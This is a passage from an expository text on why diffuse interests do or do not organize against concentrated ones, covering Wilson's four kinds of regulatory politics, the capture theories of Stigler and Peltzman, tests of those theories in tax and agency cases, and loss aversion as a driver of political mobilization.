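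Neither sample could include a harm that nobody lobbied about, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on diffuse harms. If a million people each lose $100 and never organize, their loss won't appear in the results. The citizen groups that do appear have already overcome the problem Olson described, and they may have chosen fights they expected to win. The win rates of 40 and 65 percent therefore apply only to diffuse interests that had a group lobbying for them, and could be far higher than the rate for diffuse interests in general.

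### When size helps and when it hurts

Studies of armed conflict can include a fuller list of groups, because researchers can count the groups that never fight. In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) studied 1,475 ethnic groups in 145 countries between 1960 and 2006, looking at whether each group was fighting the state in a given year in a conflict with more than 25 battle deaths. Overall, they found no significant relationship between a group's size and how often it fought.

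They expected this average to mask two opposite effects. Oil under a group's homeland is a private prize, which the members must divide. Political power and civil rights are closer to a public prize, which they can share without any member getting less.

In one model of group conflict, a group can accept an equal share of the prize or fight for all of it. Suppose a group is a tenth of the population and the burden of effort rises with the square of that effort. The group has a one in four chance of winning a fight over oil, but winning would give each member ten times an equal share. After subtracting the burden of fighting, each member can expect about 1.56 times an equal share, so the group fights. If the prize is public, a group must be more than about 62 percent of the population for fighting to be worthwhile. The advantage of a large group is that it is more likely to win.

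In the data, larger groups became less likely to fight, relative to smaller ones, as the oil in their homelands increased. Among groups with the most oil, the smaller ones fought more. But where people had few political and civil rights, larger groups were more likely to fight than smaller ones.

This evidence supports the idea that the group-size paradox depends on whether members have to divide the prize. It is weaker evidence about free riding, because Mayoral and Ray assume that a leader on each side can get the same effort from everyone. Ethnic groups also have a shared identity, and often a territory, before any dispute begins, unlike people who pay slightly too much for sugar.

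### Legitimacy as a substitute for organization

The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that diffuse interests often win, and that Olson's followers have misunderstood the obstacles these interests face. Trumbull thinks the main challenge is less to organize than to convince lawmakers that a demand is legitimate. Companies have trouble doing this because everyone can see what they stand to gain, while consumers can more easily claim to speak for the public. Consumers win through what Trumbull calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and sometimes companies unite around a public purpose, such as protecting people from harm or giving them access to goods. The book's cases include consumer credit, retailing, American drug regulation and European farm policy.

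The lobbying studies provide some support for this. Even well-funded phone companies thought they needed citizen groups as allies. In the EU, citizen groups often had the Commission and the Parliament on their side, and business did worse as disputes became more contentious. If organization and money were decisive, more conflict should have given business a chance to use its advantages.

But it's less clear that Trumbull's cases refute Olson. If regulators or companies supply most of the effort in a legitimacy coalition, then millions of consumers can win without acting together. Olson argues that they won't contribute, and in these cases they don't have to. The cases do undermine a further inference that many readers of Olson have drawn, that policy will ignore consumers because they won't organize.

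Case studies also can't establish how often diffuse interests win, because that requires counting the harms that never attracted a coalition. Businesses can appeal to the public interest too. Pareto's protectionists included nationalists who defended tariffs as a service to the country, and a company can usually point to jobs that a new rule would threaten. Legitimacy probably still helps diffuse interests more than it helps companies.

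### What is left of Olson's claim

Olson's prediction about participation is too strong, because students keep putting money into a pot that returns them two cents per euro. His prediction about organization is better supported, since business has far more lobbyists than consumers or the unemployed do. His prediction about outcomes has the least support. Once both sides have organized, knowing which is larger, richer or more concentrated barely helps predict which will win.

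The advantage of being organized may be easiest to see when only one side lobbies. Business came out ahead on average on the 39 European issues where no citizen group lobbied, although it lost ground across the whole sample. In the United States, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy with responses to more than 2,000 poll questions. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), they found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did.

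These results are consistent with the near-even record of citizen groups in Washington if having an organization at all matters most. In that case, a majority whose views appear only in polls would do worse than a much smaller group with an office and a lobbyist. Citizen groups may also avoid issues they would have lost anyway, and their absence would then explain less of business's success than it seems to.

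## Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics and how they have been tested

Olson looked at one group at a time and asked whether its members would organize. But a campaign's chances also depend on its opponents, who may be just as well organized or may not know there is a dispute. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson therefore asked of any proposed policy who would gain from it and who would lose. He introduced the idea in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book he edited about nine regulatory programs.

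Wilson called a cost or benefit concentrated if it fell on a few people, a firm, an industry or a single locality. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, notes that Wilson judged this from the point of view of the people affected, so the classification depends on what they believe they will gain or lose, which may differ greatly from what actually happens. Wilson also included non-monetary effects, counting prestige as a concentrated benefit and rising crime as a widely distributed cost.

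*Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the 1980 book, lists Wilson's names for the four possible combinations. The table gives the politics he expected from each.

| Politics | Benefits | Costs | Who organizes | Who stays quiet | Expected result | Wilson's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | Beneficiaries | The many who pay | Passes easily, and the beneficiaries influence the agency in charge | A subsidy for one product |
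| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Those who would pay | Most beneficiaries | Usually fails, unless somebody rouses wide support | Car safety laws of the 1960s |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Both sides | The general public | A bargain that both sides keep trying to revise | Rules on unfair labor practices |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Hardly anyone | Nearly everyone | Depends on general opinion and ideas about the role of government | Social Security |

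In client politics, the beneficiaries try to avoid attention, because publicity might prompt the people who pay for the policy to organize against it. If a dispute breaks out anyway, the beneficiaries defend the policy as a way to ensure safety or prevent fraud.

Entrepreneurial politics needs publicity and usually a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, reputation or money in winning a policy for people who have not organized. Wilson expected such campaigns to attack an evil, preferably one tied to a named company. A compromise that might suit everyone affected would weaken the moral appeal that wins support for the bill. The needs of the campaign may therefore shape the resulting law as much as any analysis of the problem does.

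Wilson also thought that winning a new policy was different from amending an old one. Organized groups alone can rarely persuade a government to take on a new role. That usually takes a dramatic event, unusual leadership, new people in power or a gradual change in ideas. Once the policy exists, people soon take the government's new role for granted and argue about the details.

### From harms to policies

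Wilson's table classifies policies, but many harms don't come from a policy. To apply the table to a harm, we have to choose a policy that would stop it and ask who would benefit and who would bear the costs. Suppose three factories pollute the air of a city with a million residents. Filters would cost each factory $10 million, and cleaner air would be worth $100 to each resident. Because the harm is diffuse, a rule requiring filters would have diffuse benefits, while its costs would be concentrated on three firms. The rule would fall under entrepreneurial politics, even though the residents would gain $100 million and the firms would lose only $30 million. A rule that protected human influence by restricting a few AI companies would also fall under entrepreneurial politics.

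The number of people who cause a harm matters as much as the number who suffer it:

- If the fumes come from a million drivers, a rule against them costs each driver a little and benefits everyone a little, so the politics is majoritarian.
- If one factory ruins the catch of six fishing companies, both sides have a lot at stake and the politics is interest-group.
- If planes disturb one village, and a longer route would add a dollar to every ticket, the villagers are in the position of a client. They have a strong reason to organize, and the passengers have little reason to resist.

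The choice of remedy can also change the politics. If the government compensates the fishing companies out of general taxation, the factory has no reason to object and each taxpayer pays very little. Victims of a concentrated harm may therefore find it easier to win compensation than to stop the harm.

When a policy causes the harm, enacting it and repealing it can involve different kinds of politics. Enacting a sugar tariff is client politics, but repealing it is entrepreneurial politics, in which the producers have the advantage of defending existing law.

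### Stigler's theory and Peltzman's amendment

Wilson was responding to a simpler theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them. In Wilson's terms, Stigler expected most regulation to be client politics.

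Stigler thought that an industry with enough political power would usually try to keep out new competitors. It might even prefer this to a subsidy, which would attract new firms to claim a share of the money. American quotas on imported oil cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share it with newcomers.

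He also compared state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where more of the roads were well surfaced, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. For each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul, the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

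These results fit Wilson's table at least as well as Stigler's theory. Railroads and farmers both had political power and wanted opposite things, which is interest-group politics. Stigler included road quality because he expected the public, a diffuse interest, to worry about damage to highways. But the effect of road quality was statistically weak for six-wheel trucks, and he acknowledged that states might build better roads where trucks were more useful.

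Stigler made a bolder claim in a later essay, which Croley (2000) quotes in *Public Interested Regulation*. He wrote that, "temporary accidents aside", a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action would never lose to a group with less to gain and higher costs.

The economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician wants support from an industry, which likes high profits, and from consumers, who dislike high prices. Suppose a product costs $1 to make, and consumers buy (3 − p) million units at a price of p dollars. The industry's profit in millions of dollars is

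(p − 1) × (3 − p)

Profit peaks at $1 million when the price is $2. A price of $1.90 would reduce profit by only $10,000 but make consumers $105,000 better off. The politician would therefore prefer $1.90 to $2 unless a dollar of profit won more than ten times as much support as a dollar gained by consumers. Even then, a smaller price cut would be worthwhile, because profit hardly changes near its peak.

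The industry can still expect to get something. If the price rises from $1 to $1.10, the industry gains $190,000 and consumers lose $195,000. The politician would allow the increase if a dollar of profit won 3 percent more support than a dollar of benefit to consumers.

In Peltzman's theory, an industry gets part of what it wants, and consumers bear only part of the harm they would otherwise have borne. Consumers don't have to organize to get this result, as long as they notice the price and hold the politician responsible. The model can therefore explain why a government might limit a diffuse harm that has met no organized resistance.

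### Why Wilson rejected a single theory of capture

Stigler's theory is one version of capture theory, which holds that the firms an agency regulates come to control it. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson thought such theories were misguided and sent some of his students to test them by studying government agencies.

Wilson had already used car safety as a case in 1973. Congress passed safety laws in the 1960s despite the objections of well-organized businesses. In his 1979 article *Warring Critiques of Regulation*, Robert Reich used the people who would benefit from safer cars as his example of a group too large and too little affected to organize easily. Both accounts could be right, because a law can pass even if its beneficiaries haven't organized.

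Stigler had pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But in 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's control over routes and fares. *Temporary Accidents?* (Magill 2008) cites Wilson for the point that Stigler's theory could not explain such deregulation. Wilson's table fits it better, because deregulation was a new proposal with diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. However, the table doesn't explain why Congress acted in 1978 and not twenty years earlier, when the costs and benefits were distributed in much the same way.

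Wilson also argued that if capture happens, we should expect groups other than businesses to capture agencies too. He suggested that professors would try to capture the National Science Foundation, and teachers the Department of Education (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

Finally, an agency may favor an industry that doesn't control it. DeLong reports that officials often cared most about avoiding a catastrophe. For the Civil Aeronautics Board, that meant a major airline going bankrupt, not passengers paying higher fares because airlines didn't compete. This fear would lead the board to protect airlines even if none had lobbied it. Officials also feared ridicule, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would not seriously consider charging firms for their pollution, because critics could accuse it of selling licenses to pollute.

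Wilson concluded that a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as useful as a single explanation of disease. The studies in his book are enough to reject the claim that industries always capture their regulators, but they can't show how often capture happens. Wilson admitted that he chose the agencies without a particular plan, and DeLong found the chapters too unsystematic to be entirely convincing.

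### Do taxes with concentrated costs last?

Tax loopholes are a good example of client politics, since each is worth a lot to a few taxpayers and costs everyone else a little. Closing them is entrepreneurial politics. In *Making Impossible Tax Reform Possible*, Camic (2012) describes how rarely this has worked in the United States. Congress closed some loopholes in 1969 but reopened most of them over the next few years. When President Carter asked for broad reform in 1978, Congress instead passed a law with new tax breaks for railroads, record manufacturers and two Arkansas chicken farmers, among others.

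The major exception was the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which leading politicians from both parties pushed through despite strong opposition from interest groups. It abolished hundreds of tax breaks, replaced a series of rates rising to 50 percent with two rates of 15 and 28 percent, and cut taxes for four out of five individual taxpayers. But Congress soon began adding tax breaks again, and their number grew rapidly between 1986 and 2010.

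The 1986 law is evidence against the claim that such reforms can't pass, but its later history supports Wilson's reasoning. The losers still had a lot to gain from getting their tax breaks back and could try again every year, while most of the winners had no reason to watch for each new exception. A study that looked only at whether reforms passed would have counted the law as a clear victory for a diffuse interest.

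Camic's solution was to earmark taxes, or reserve their revenue for a particular purpose. If a tax pays for schools, people who care about schools have a reason to defend it. She tested this idea in a later paper, *Public Choice Theory & Earmarked Taxes*, under the name Susannah Camic Tahk. Theodore Seto, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2014, called it the first rigorous empirical support for Wilson's hypothesis.

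Tahk studied 1,497 earmarked state taxes between 1997 and 2005. She rated the concentration of each tax's costs from 0 to 3, did the same for its benefits, and calculated

(concentration of costs) − (concentration of benefits)

The resulting score runs from −3, for a tax that many people pay and a few benefit from, to +3, for a tax that a few pay and many benefit from. New Hampshire's tax on business profits, which funds education, had a low score. Nevada's tax on certain minerals, which funds local governments and debt payments, had a high score.

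Taxes with higher scores tended to have less revenue growth, as Wilson's theory would predict. The relationship was statistically significant after Tahk adjusted for each state's GDP, GDP per person and revenue per person. Revenue from all the earmarked taxes together rose by 58 percent, more than revenue from any major federal tax. But that comparison is weak evidence about earmarking, because Congress cut federal income tax rates in 2001 and 2003.

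Tahk's evidence covers how well existing taxes raise money and doesn't show which taxes are easier to enact. Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to politics. Revenue from a tax on one mineral rises and falls with that mineral's price and output, which may barely affect the state's total GDP. If taxes with concentrated costs often fall on declining industries, their revenue would grow slowly even if nobody lobbied against them.

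Seto complained that the scoring was subjective, and asked why education, which benefits many voters, should count as a concentrated benefit while a tax on business profits counts as a diffuse cost. The subtraction also gives interest-group and majoritarian politics the same score. A tax with highly concentrated costs and benefits scores 3 − 3 = 0, and so does a tax that everyone pays and everyone benefits from. At best, Tahk's result supports only the contrast between client and entrepreneurial politics.

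### Croley's cases of agencies that served diffuse interests

Croley looked for cases in which federal agencies had favored diffuse interests over organized opponents. The 2000 article describes three:

- In 1997, the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in the air, after the American Lung Association sued it for failing to update them on time. The agency estimated that its proposal would save 15,000 lives a year and cost $6 billion to $9 billion a year. Carmakers, coal producers, and oil and electricity companies spent millions of dollars opposing it.
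- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to regulate tobacco products after public interest groups petitioned it. The main beneficiaries were children and future smokers, most of whom couldn't vote.
- The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, let them offer more financial products, including insurance. Insurers and securities firms objected, while economists expected consumers to gain from the competition.

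Croley's 2007 book added three more cases: limits on road building in national forests, a do-not-call list for telemarketers, and a rule requiring lawyers to act against corporate fraud.

Croley's explanation is that agencies make it easier for a large group to be heard. When an agency writes a rule, it has to consider the evidence people send in. One good argument may count for more than ten thousand letters that repeat it, and a single dissatisfied group can sue the agency. In terms of Battaglini and Palfrey's model, the number of people who need to take part is close to one, so it hardly matters if everyone else free rides.

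Magill found this only partly convincing. Agencies need political allies as well as evidence, and companies can often afford the best lawyers. An official who wants to help an industry can follow the same procedures as one who wants to help the public. Courts also require agencies to justify changes to rules, which helps whoever prefers the existing ones.

Several of the victories didn't last either. Congress limited the EPA's rules in some ways, the Supreme Court struck down the tobacco rule, and the next administration cut back the forest rule. Half of Croley's six cases could count as Stigler's "temporary accidents" if the term includes agency rules that another part of government later weakens.

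The larger problem is that Croley chose the three examples in his 2000 article partly because diffuse interests seemed to have won, as he openly says. This is a reasonable way to challenge Stigler's claim that such victories hardly ever happen. But without comparable cases in which diffuse interests lost, it can't show why they won in these three. Magill points to many rules that favored concentrated interests, including those that protected broadcasters from cable television and those that let ranchers and mining companies use federal land cheaply.

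### Choosing the category after the result

Wilson's theory is harder to refute than Stigler's because it can fit any result. If a rule against polluters fails, we can say that its costs were too concentrated, and if it passes, we can say that a policy entrepreneur overcame this obstacle. Both explanations may be true, but to make a prediction, we would need to know beforehand when an entrepreneur is likely to appear and succeed.

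Many policies also fit more than one category. The Comptroller's decision was entrepreneurial politics if we compare consumers with insurers, but interest-group politics if we compare banks with insurers. The EPA's limits would burden a few large industries, but vehicles also caused some of the pollution, so drivers might have to pay too. A researcher who already knows the outcome can easily emphasize whichever group makes that outcome look predictable.

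A textbook chapter, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, uses background checks at American gun shows to illustrate the problem. About 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favored stronger checks, but Congress repeatedly rejected them. If the cost is a small inconvenience for millions of gun buyers and the benefit is greater safety for everyone, this is majoritarian politics, and such a popular measure should have passed. If the main cost is lost sales for gun manufacturers, it is entrepreneurial politics, and Wilson would have expected the measure to fail.

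The chapter keeps Wilson's four names but sorts policies by whether their supporters and opponents have organized. It drops his distinction between concentrated and diffuse effects because politics can change who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. This makes sense for someone planning a campaign, who needs to know which opponents are active now. But it doesn't help explain why some victims organize and others don't, because it starts from which groups have already organized. It also defines an organized group partly by its ability to reward or punish politicians, so it's unsurprising if organized groups tend to get their way.

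A related difficulty with Wilson's emphasis on perception is that campaigns try to change how people see a policy. An industry that wants protection from competitors can present it as a safety measure, so that a concentrated benefit looks diffuse. A policy entrepreneur can persuade people that a small cost is part of a serious injustice. If researchers measure perceptions only after the campaign, they may be measuring the campaign's success rather than the conditions in which it began.

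Which of Wilson's categories a policy falls into also depends on what people compare it with. Gustavsson gives the example of a Swedish proposal to cut the marginal tax rate on a group of high earners from 65 to 60 percent. Compared with the existing rate, the cut is client politics, because it benefits a few people at the expense of the majority. But if the comparison is with having no income tax, even the lower rate takes from a few people to benefit the majority, which makes it entrepreneurial politics.

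DeLong reports an objection from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, that often nobody knows who will gain or lose. People can't organize around a stake they don't know they have, and a researcher who works out the costs and benefits years later will wrongly assume people knew them at the time.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a list of harms and possible remedies, including remedies that no legislator proposed. The European study of 70 proposed laws left out such remedies. It also classified lobbies by type but did not sort policies by who would gain and who would lose.

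The researchers would have to classify each remedy without knowing what happened to it. They could measure concentration by, for example, the largest payer's share of the total cost and the largest beneficiary's share of the total benefit. If a rule would cost $100 million and one company would pay $30 million, the largest payer's share is 0.3. If no one would pay more than $100, it is at most one in a million. Olson used the same fractions to work out whether one member would pay for a whole campaign. To allow for perception, the researchers would survey the people affected before any campaign began.

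They would then record whether each remedy was proposed, whether it passed, and how much of it was still in force ten years later. Wilson's theory allows some entrepreneurial proposals to pass, but it implies that they pass less often than client proposals with similar public support, and that opponents weaken more of them afterwards. The researchers would need to report results for each of the four categories separately, because a single score like Tahk's would merge two of them.

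American states offer a way to test Wilson's theory, because they often consider similar bills in different economies. Suppose many states debate the same tax on a mineral, with the revenue going to the general budget. In some states one company mines nearly all of the mineral, while in others hundreds of small firms do. The tax's purpose and beneficiaries would be much the same everywhere, but its costs would be more concentrated in the states with one dominant company. If the tax passed as often and lasted as long in both groups of states, that would be strong evidence against Wilson's theory.

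## How loss and threat move people to act

Most people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Olson's calculation, however, counts a dollar lost the same as a dollar never gained. If loss aversion carries over to politics, a threat to something people already have should mobilize a group that would ignore an equally valuable opportunity.

### What a loss weighs

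Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, a description of how people make risky choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, the state of affairs with which they compare it. This is often whatever they have now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value that a person puts on a change of x dollars:

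v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

On this scale, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129, because losses are multiplied by 2.25. The exponent of 0.88 is less than 1, so each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before, and losing $200 hurts less than twice as much as losing $100.

In one study, 25 graduate students each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums of imaginary money. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202.

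Later research puts the loss weight a little lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Two earlier reviews found lower values, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One found 1.31 across 17 studies of financial lotteries, and the other found 1.49 to 1.73 across 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Loss aversion therefore looks real, but choosing a gamble or a brand is very different from joining a campaign.

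### Why spreading a loss should make it worse

Suppose a measure takes $100 from one person. On Tversky and Kahneman's scale, that loss has a value of about −129. If the measure instead takes $1 from each of 100 people, each loss has a value of −2.25, and the total is −225.

| People sharing a $100 loss | Loss to each | Value to each | Total value | Worth acting if the burden is 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
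| 1 | $100 | −129 | −129 | Yes |
| 10 | $10 | −17.1 | −171 | Yes |
| 100 | $1 | −2.25 | −225 | No |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | −0.30 | −297 | No |

Splitting a loss equally among N people multiplies the total suffering by N^0.12, whatever the loss weight. The total grows because the first dollar a person loses hurts more than the hundredth, and a widely spread loss takes only the first few dollars from each person. Pareto's thousand people, losing one franc each, would together suffer about 2.3 times as much as one person who lost the whole thousand francs.

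Prospect theory describes one person's choices, so adding up values across people is an extra assumption, and a doubtful one if some are much richer than others. Still, the value function doesn't explain why a diffuse harm should meet less resistance than a concentrated one, and if anything it suggests a diffuse harm should meet more. Something else must stop the hundred people from acting on what they feel, and it is enough that acting takes each of them a fixed amount of time, effort or money.

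Suppose that making a complaint takes an evening, a burden of 5 on the same scale, and that anyone who complains gets their own money back. A loss then has to be more than about $2.48 to be worth complaining about. If 40 people share the $100 loss, all of them complain, but if 41 share it, none do, even though the total hurt is slightly greater.

Loss aversion lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. The same person would give up an evening for a gain only if it was more than about $6.23, so loss aversion changes how they respond to sums between roughly $2.50 and $6.20. Loss aversion also does little to reduce free riding. In the earlier example of a million people, a dollar given to the campaign saved the giver a hundredth of a cent. Even if people weigh that saving two and a half times as heavily, it is worth only a fortieth of a cent to them.

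### Joining a group as a gamble

Prospect theory makes a second prediction that matters for groups. Tversky and Kahneman report that people often prefer a substantial chance of a larger loss to a smaller, certain loss. Someone who pays dues to a campaign takes this kind of risk, because if the campaign fails, they lose the dues as well as what it was meant to protect.

Suppose that $10 in dues gives a person a one in ten chance of saving $100 that they would otherwise certainly lose. Joining breaks even in dollars on average. Doing nothing has a value of −129.5. Joining means a 90 percent chance of losing $110 and a 10 percent chance of losing $10, for an average value of −128.4, so joining is slightly better.

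If the same dues instead give a one in ten chance of gaining $100, doing nothing has a value of 0 and joining has a value of −10.1, so the person stays out. The dues, the odds and the sum at stake are the same in both cases, but the person pays only when threatened with a loss. These figures use the stated odds, but adjusting them for how people misjudge probabilities, using the 1992 estimates, doesn't change either decision.

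In a large group, the chance that one person's dues decide the outcome is far lower than one in ten, but the example shows why the political scientist John Mark Hansen expected threats to attract members. In *The Political Economy of Group Membership* (1985), he built a model in which people respond more to collective goods in threatening times. He tested it on changes over time in the membership of three American organizations, the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders, and concluded that the evidence supported the model.

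According to Wikisum's *Hansen*, a set of anonymous student notes whose host doesn't vouch for their accuracy, part of the evidence was that subsidies were associated with larger membership gains when incomes were low. That would be indirect evidence about threat, since low incomes affect people in many other ways. Membership totals also can't show whether worried people joined on their own or organizations recruited harder when they had a threat to talk about.

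### Appeals that describe a threat

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about a threat. Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, worked with the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion rights group. They sent letters to 9,000 women in one county who were registered Democrats but not NARAL members. Each letter asked for a donation and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton for the recipient to sign and return.

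One version added that powerful members of Congress were trying to restrict abortion and that women would "lose many of the rights they currently have". Another added that powerful members of Congress were trying to remove existing restrictions and that women would gain rights. The control version included neither message.

| Letter | Donors | Share who gave | Postcards returned | Share who returned one |
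|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 0.23% | 28 | 1.08% |
| Threat | 11 | 0.43% | 23 | 0.91% |
| Opportunity | 10 | 0.39% | 39 | 1.52% |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not, but this result is very fragile. The threat letter attracted one more donor than the opportunity letter, and its advantage over the control letter was only marginally significant, on a one-tailed test at the 10 percent level. The opportunity letter's effect on postcards was significant by the same lenient standard, and the threat letter did slightly worse than the control on that measure.

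They suggested that people choose the action that fits the situation. Someone who expects a fight in Congress may want to pay for lobbying, while someone who hears that allies are already at work may think it more useful to encourage a friendly president. They also pointed out that these women had probably ignored many earlier appeals from NARAL, which could have made any effect of threat look smaller than it would be elsewhere. Their earlier surveys had found a clearer link between threat and donations.

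A much larger set of experiments found that negative framing had almost no effect. In *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019) worked with two campaigning organizations to test phone scripts. In the first experiment, callers encouraged people to vote in 2010, either to improve the economy and enjoy clean air and water or to avoid job losses and protect clean air and water. In the other three, callers asked people to oppose a governor's plan to weaken an environmental rule and offered to connect them immediately to the governor's office.

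| Experiment | People reached | Acted after positive script | Acted after negative script | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 2010 | 17,117 | 37.2% | 38.0% | 0.8 |
| Carbon pollution, December 2011 | 1,040 | 20.8% | 19.3% | −1.5 |
| Oil and gas waste, January 2012 | 974 | 20.2% | 26.0% | 5.8 |
| Oil and gas waste, April 2012 | 2,057 | 22.9% | 23.3% | 0.3 |

Only the January result was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment in April with the same scripts and twice as many people. Across all four experiments, the negative script's advantage was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate makes a true average advantage of more than about 2.5 points unlikely.

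However, in the three experiments about environmental rules, both scripts told people that the governor wanted to get rid of a protection they already had. The positive script then described the benefits of keeping it, and the negative script described the harm from losing it. More than a fifth of the people contacted agreed to call. These experiments are good evidence that gloomier wording adds little. Because everyone heard about the threat, we can't tell from them how many people would have called without it.

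### Threats to something people already have

American pensioners are a better test of how people respond to an actual threat. In 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for early retirees and delaying scheduled increases that kept benefits in line with prices. Older people sent Congress a surge of letters, as Campbell describes in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, and the government soon dropped such proposals. Letter writing surged again when later proposals threatened Social Security or Medicare, the health insurance program for older people.

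The usual causes of political activity, such as income and education, don't easily explain these surges. Older people did not suddenly become richer or better educated in 1981 and then lose these advantages once the threat had passed. The timing doesn't prove that the letters made politicians drop the proposals, though, since politicians can have other reasons to abandon an unpopular plan.

Older Americans who depended most on Social Security were also the most politically active over it. In 1992, the poorest two-fifths got over 80 percent of their income from the program, while the richest fifth got 18 percent. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that political activity over Social Security fell as income rose, most strongly for letter writing. This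 is what we would expect if people act more when they have more at stake, and we would expect it even if they minded losses no more than gains.

People have also written in large numbers to ask for more. Yellin, in *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, describes massive letter-writing campaigns in the 1950s, when Congress repeatedly raised Social Security benefits and extended them to new occupations. Ordinary people can therefore mobilize without a threat. However, benefits did not yet rise automatically with prices, so some of the writers may have wanted to recover what they had lost to inflation, which would be consistent with loss aversion.

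This reply shows how easily a convenient reference point can rescue the theory. The 1981 proposals raise the same difficulty. Delaying an increase would not have reduced the dollar amount of anybody's check, so it counts as a loss only if pensioners were comparing their checks with the ones they expected. They probably were, but a researcher who decides this after seeing the letters isn't testing the theory. Slow changes are even harder to assess, because the reference point may move.

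The sociologist David Snow and three colleagues proposed a more specific reference point in 1998, in *Disrupting the "Quotidian"*. They argued that people are especially likely to act together when something upsets the everyday routines they take for granted. They described four kinds of disruption:

- an accident that makes a community feel unsafe, such as a failure at a nuclear plant
- an intrusion into places that people regard as their own, such as their homes and neighborhoods
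- a sudden fall in the resources that people live on
- a marked change in how the authorities control people, for instance in a prison

By this account, equal financial losses can have very different effects. A family that has to move because its rent went up loses its routines, while one that saves a little less each month does not. The woman with lung disease in the earlier example breathed the fumes for thirty years before her routines changed. When they did, her neighbors were still going about their normal lives. The argument's weakness is that people endure many disruptions without protesting, so a list of disruptions that led to protest can't show how often disruption leads to protest.

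Kelly Bergstrand, another sociologist, applied loss aversion to protest more directly in *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (2014). She combined it with omission bias, the tendency to mind a harmful act more than an equally harmful failure to act. Closing a village clinic is both a loss and an act. Never opening one may leave the villagers just as far from a doctor, but it takes nothing from them and requires no one to act. Both biases would lead us to expect more protest over the closure, so comparing the two cases can't show which bias matters more.

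### Cuts, expansions and blame

The political scientist Paul Pierson studied Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to shrink public spending in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). He argued that cutting a welfare program involves different politics from creating one. A government that introduces a pension can claim credit with the people who receive it, but a government that cuts the pension has to take something from people who know what they are getting and have planned their lives around it.

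If a program pays a million people $100 a month and is funded by a hundred million taxpayers, a $10 cut in the monthly payment costs each recipient $10 and saves each taxpayer ten cents. A $10 increase does the reverse. In Wilson's terms, the cut is entrepreneurial politics and the increase is client politics. Even without loss aversion, we would therefore expect recipients to defeat many cuts and win many increases.

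Loss aversion is another reason recipients resist a cut more strongly than a refusal to grant an increase. On Tversky and Kahneman's scale, losing $10 has a value of −17.1 to a recipient and gaining $10 has a value of 7.6, so recipients should fight a cut more than twice as hard as they would campaign for an equal increase. The increase also imposes losses on taxpayers, but each loses only ten cents and is unlikely to spend an evening opposing it.

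Other explanations for this contrast don't depend on how people feel about losses. People who already receive a benefit have a reason to stay in touch with the organizations that defend it, while those who would gain from an expansion may not know that they would. Opponents of a cut also have the usual advantage of defending existing policy. So Pierson's argument about cuts could be right even if people gave losses and equal gains the same weight.

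A program's design can create further obstacles, and Campbell (2012), in *Policy makes Politics*, cites Pierson's work on Social Security as an example. Taxes on today's workers pay for today's pensions. If the government moved workers to private accounts, they would have to save for their own retirement while still paying for their parents'.

Politicians who want to cut a program anyway try to avoid the blame. Pierson described three strategies:

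- Obfuscation makes the cut hard to notice. In 1980, Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with wages when they grew faster than prices. If wages outpace prices by 2 percent a year, a pension linked only to prices is about a third lower after 20 years than one linked to wages, yet no pensioner ever sees a smaller payment.
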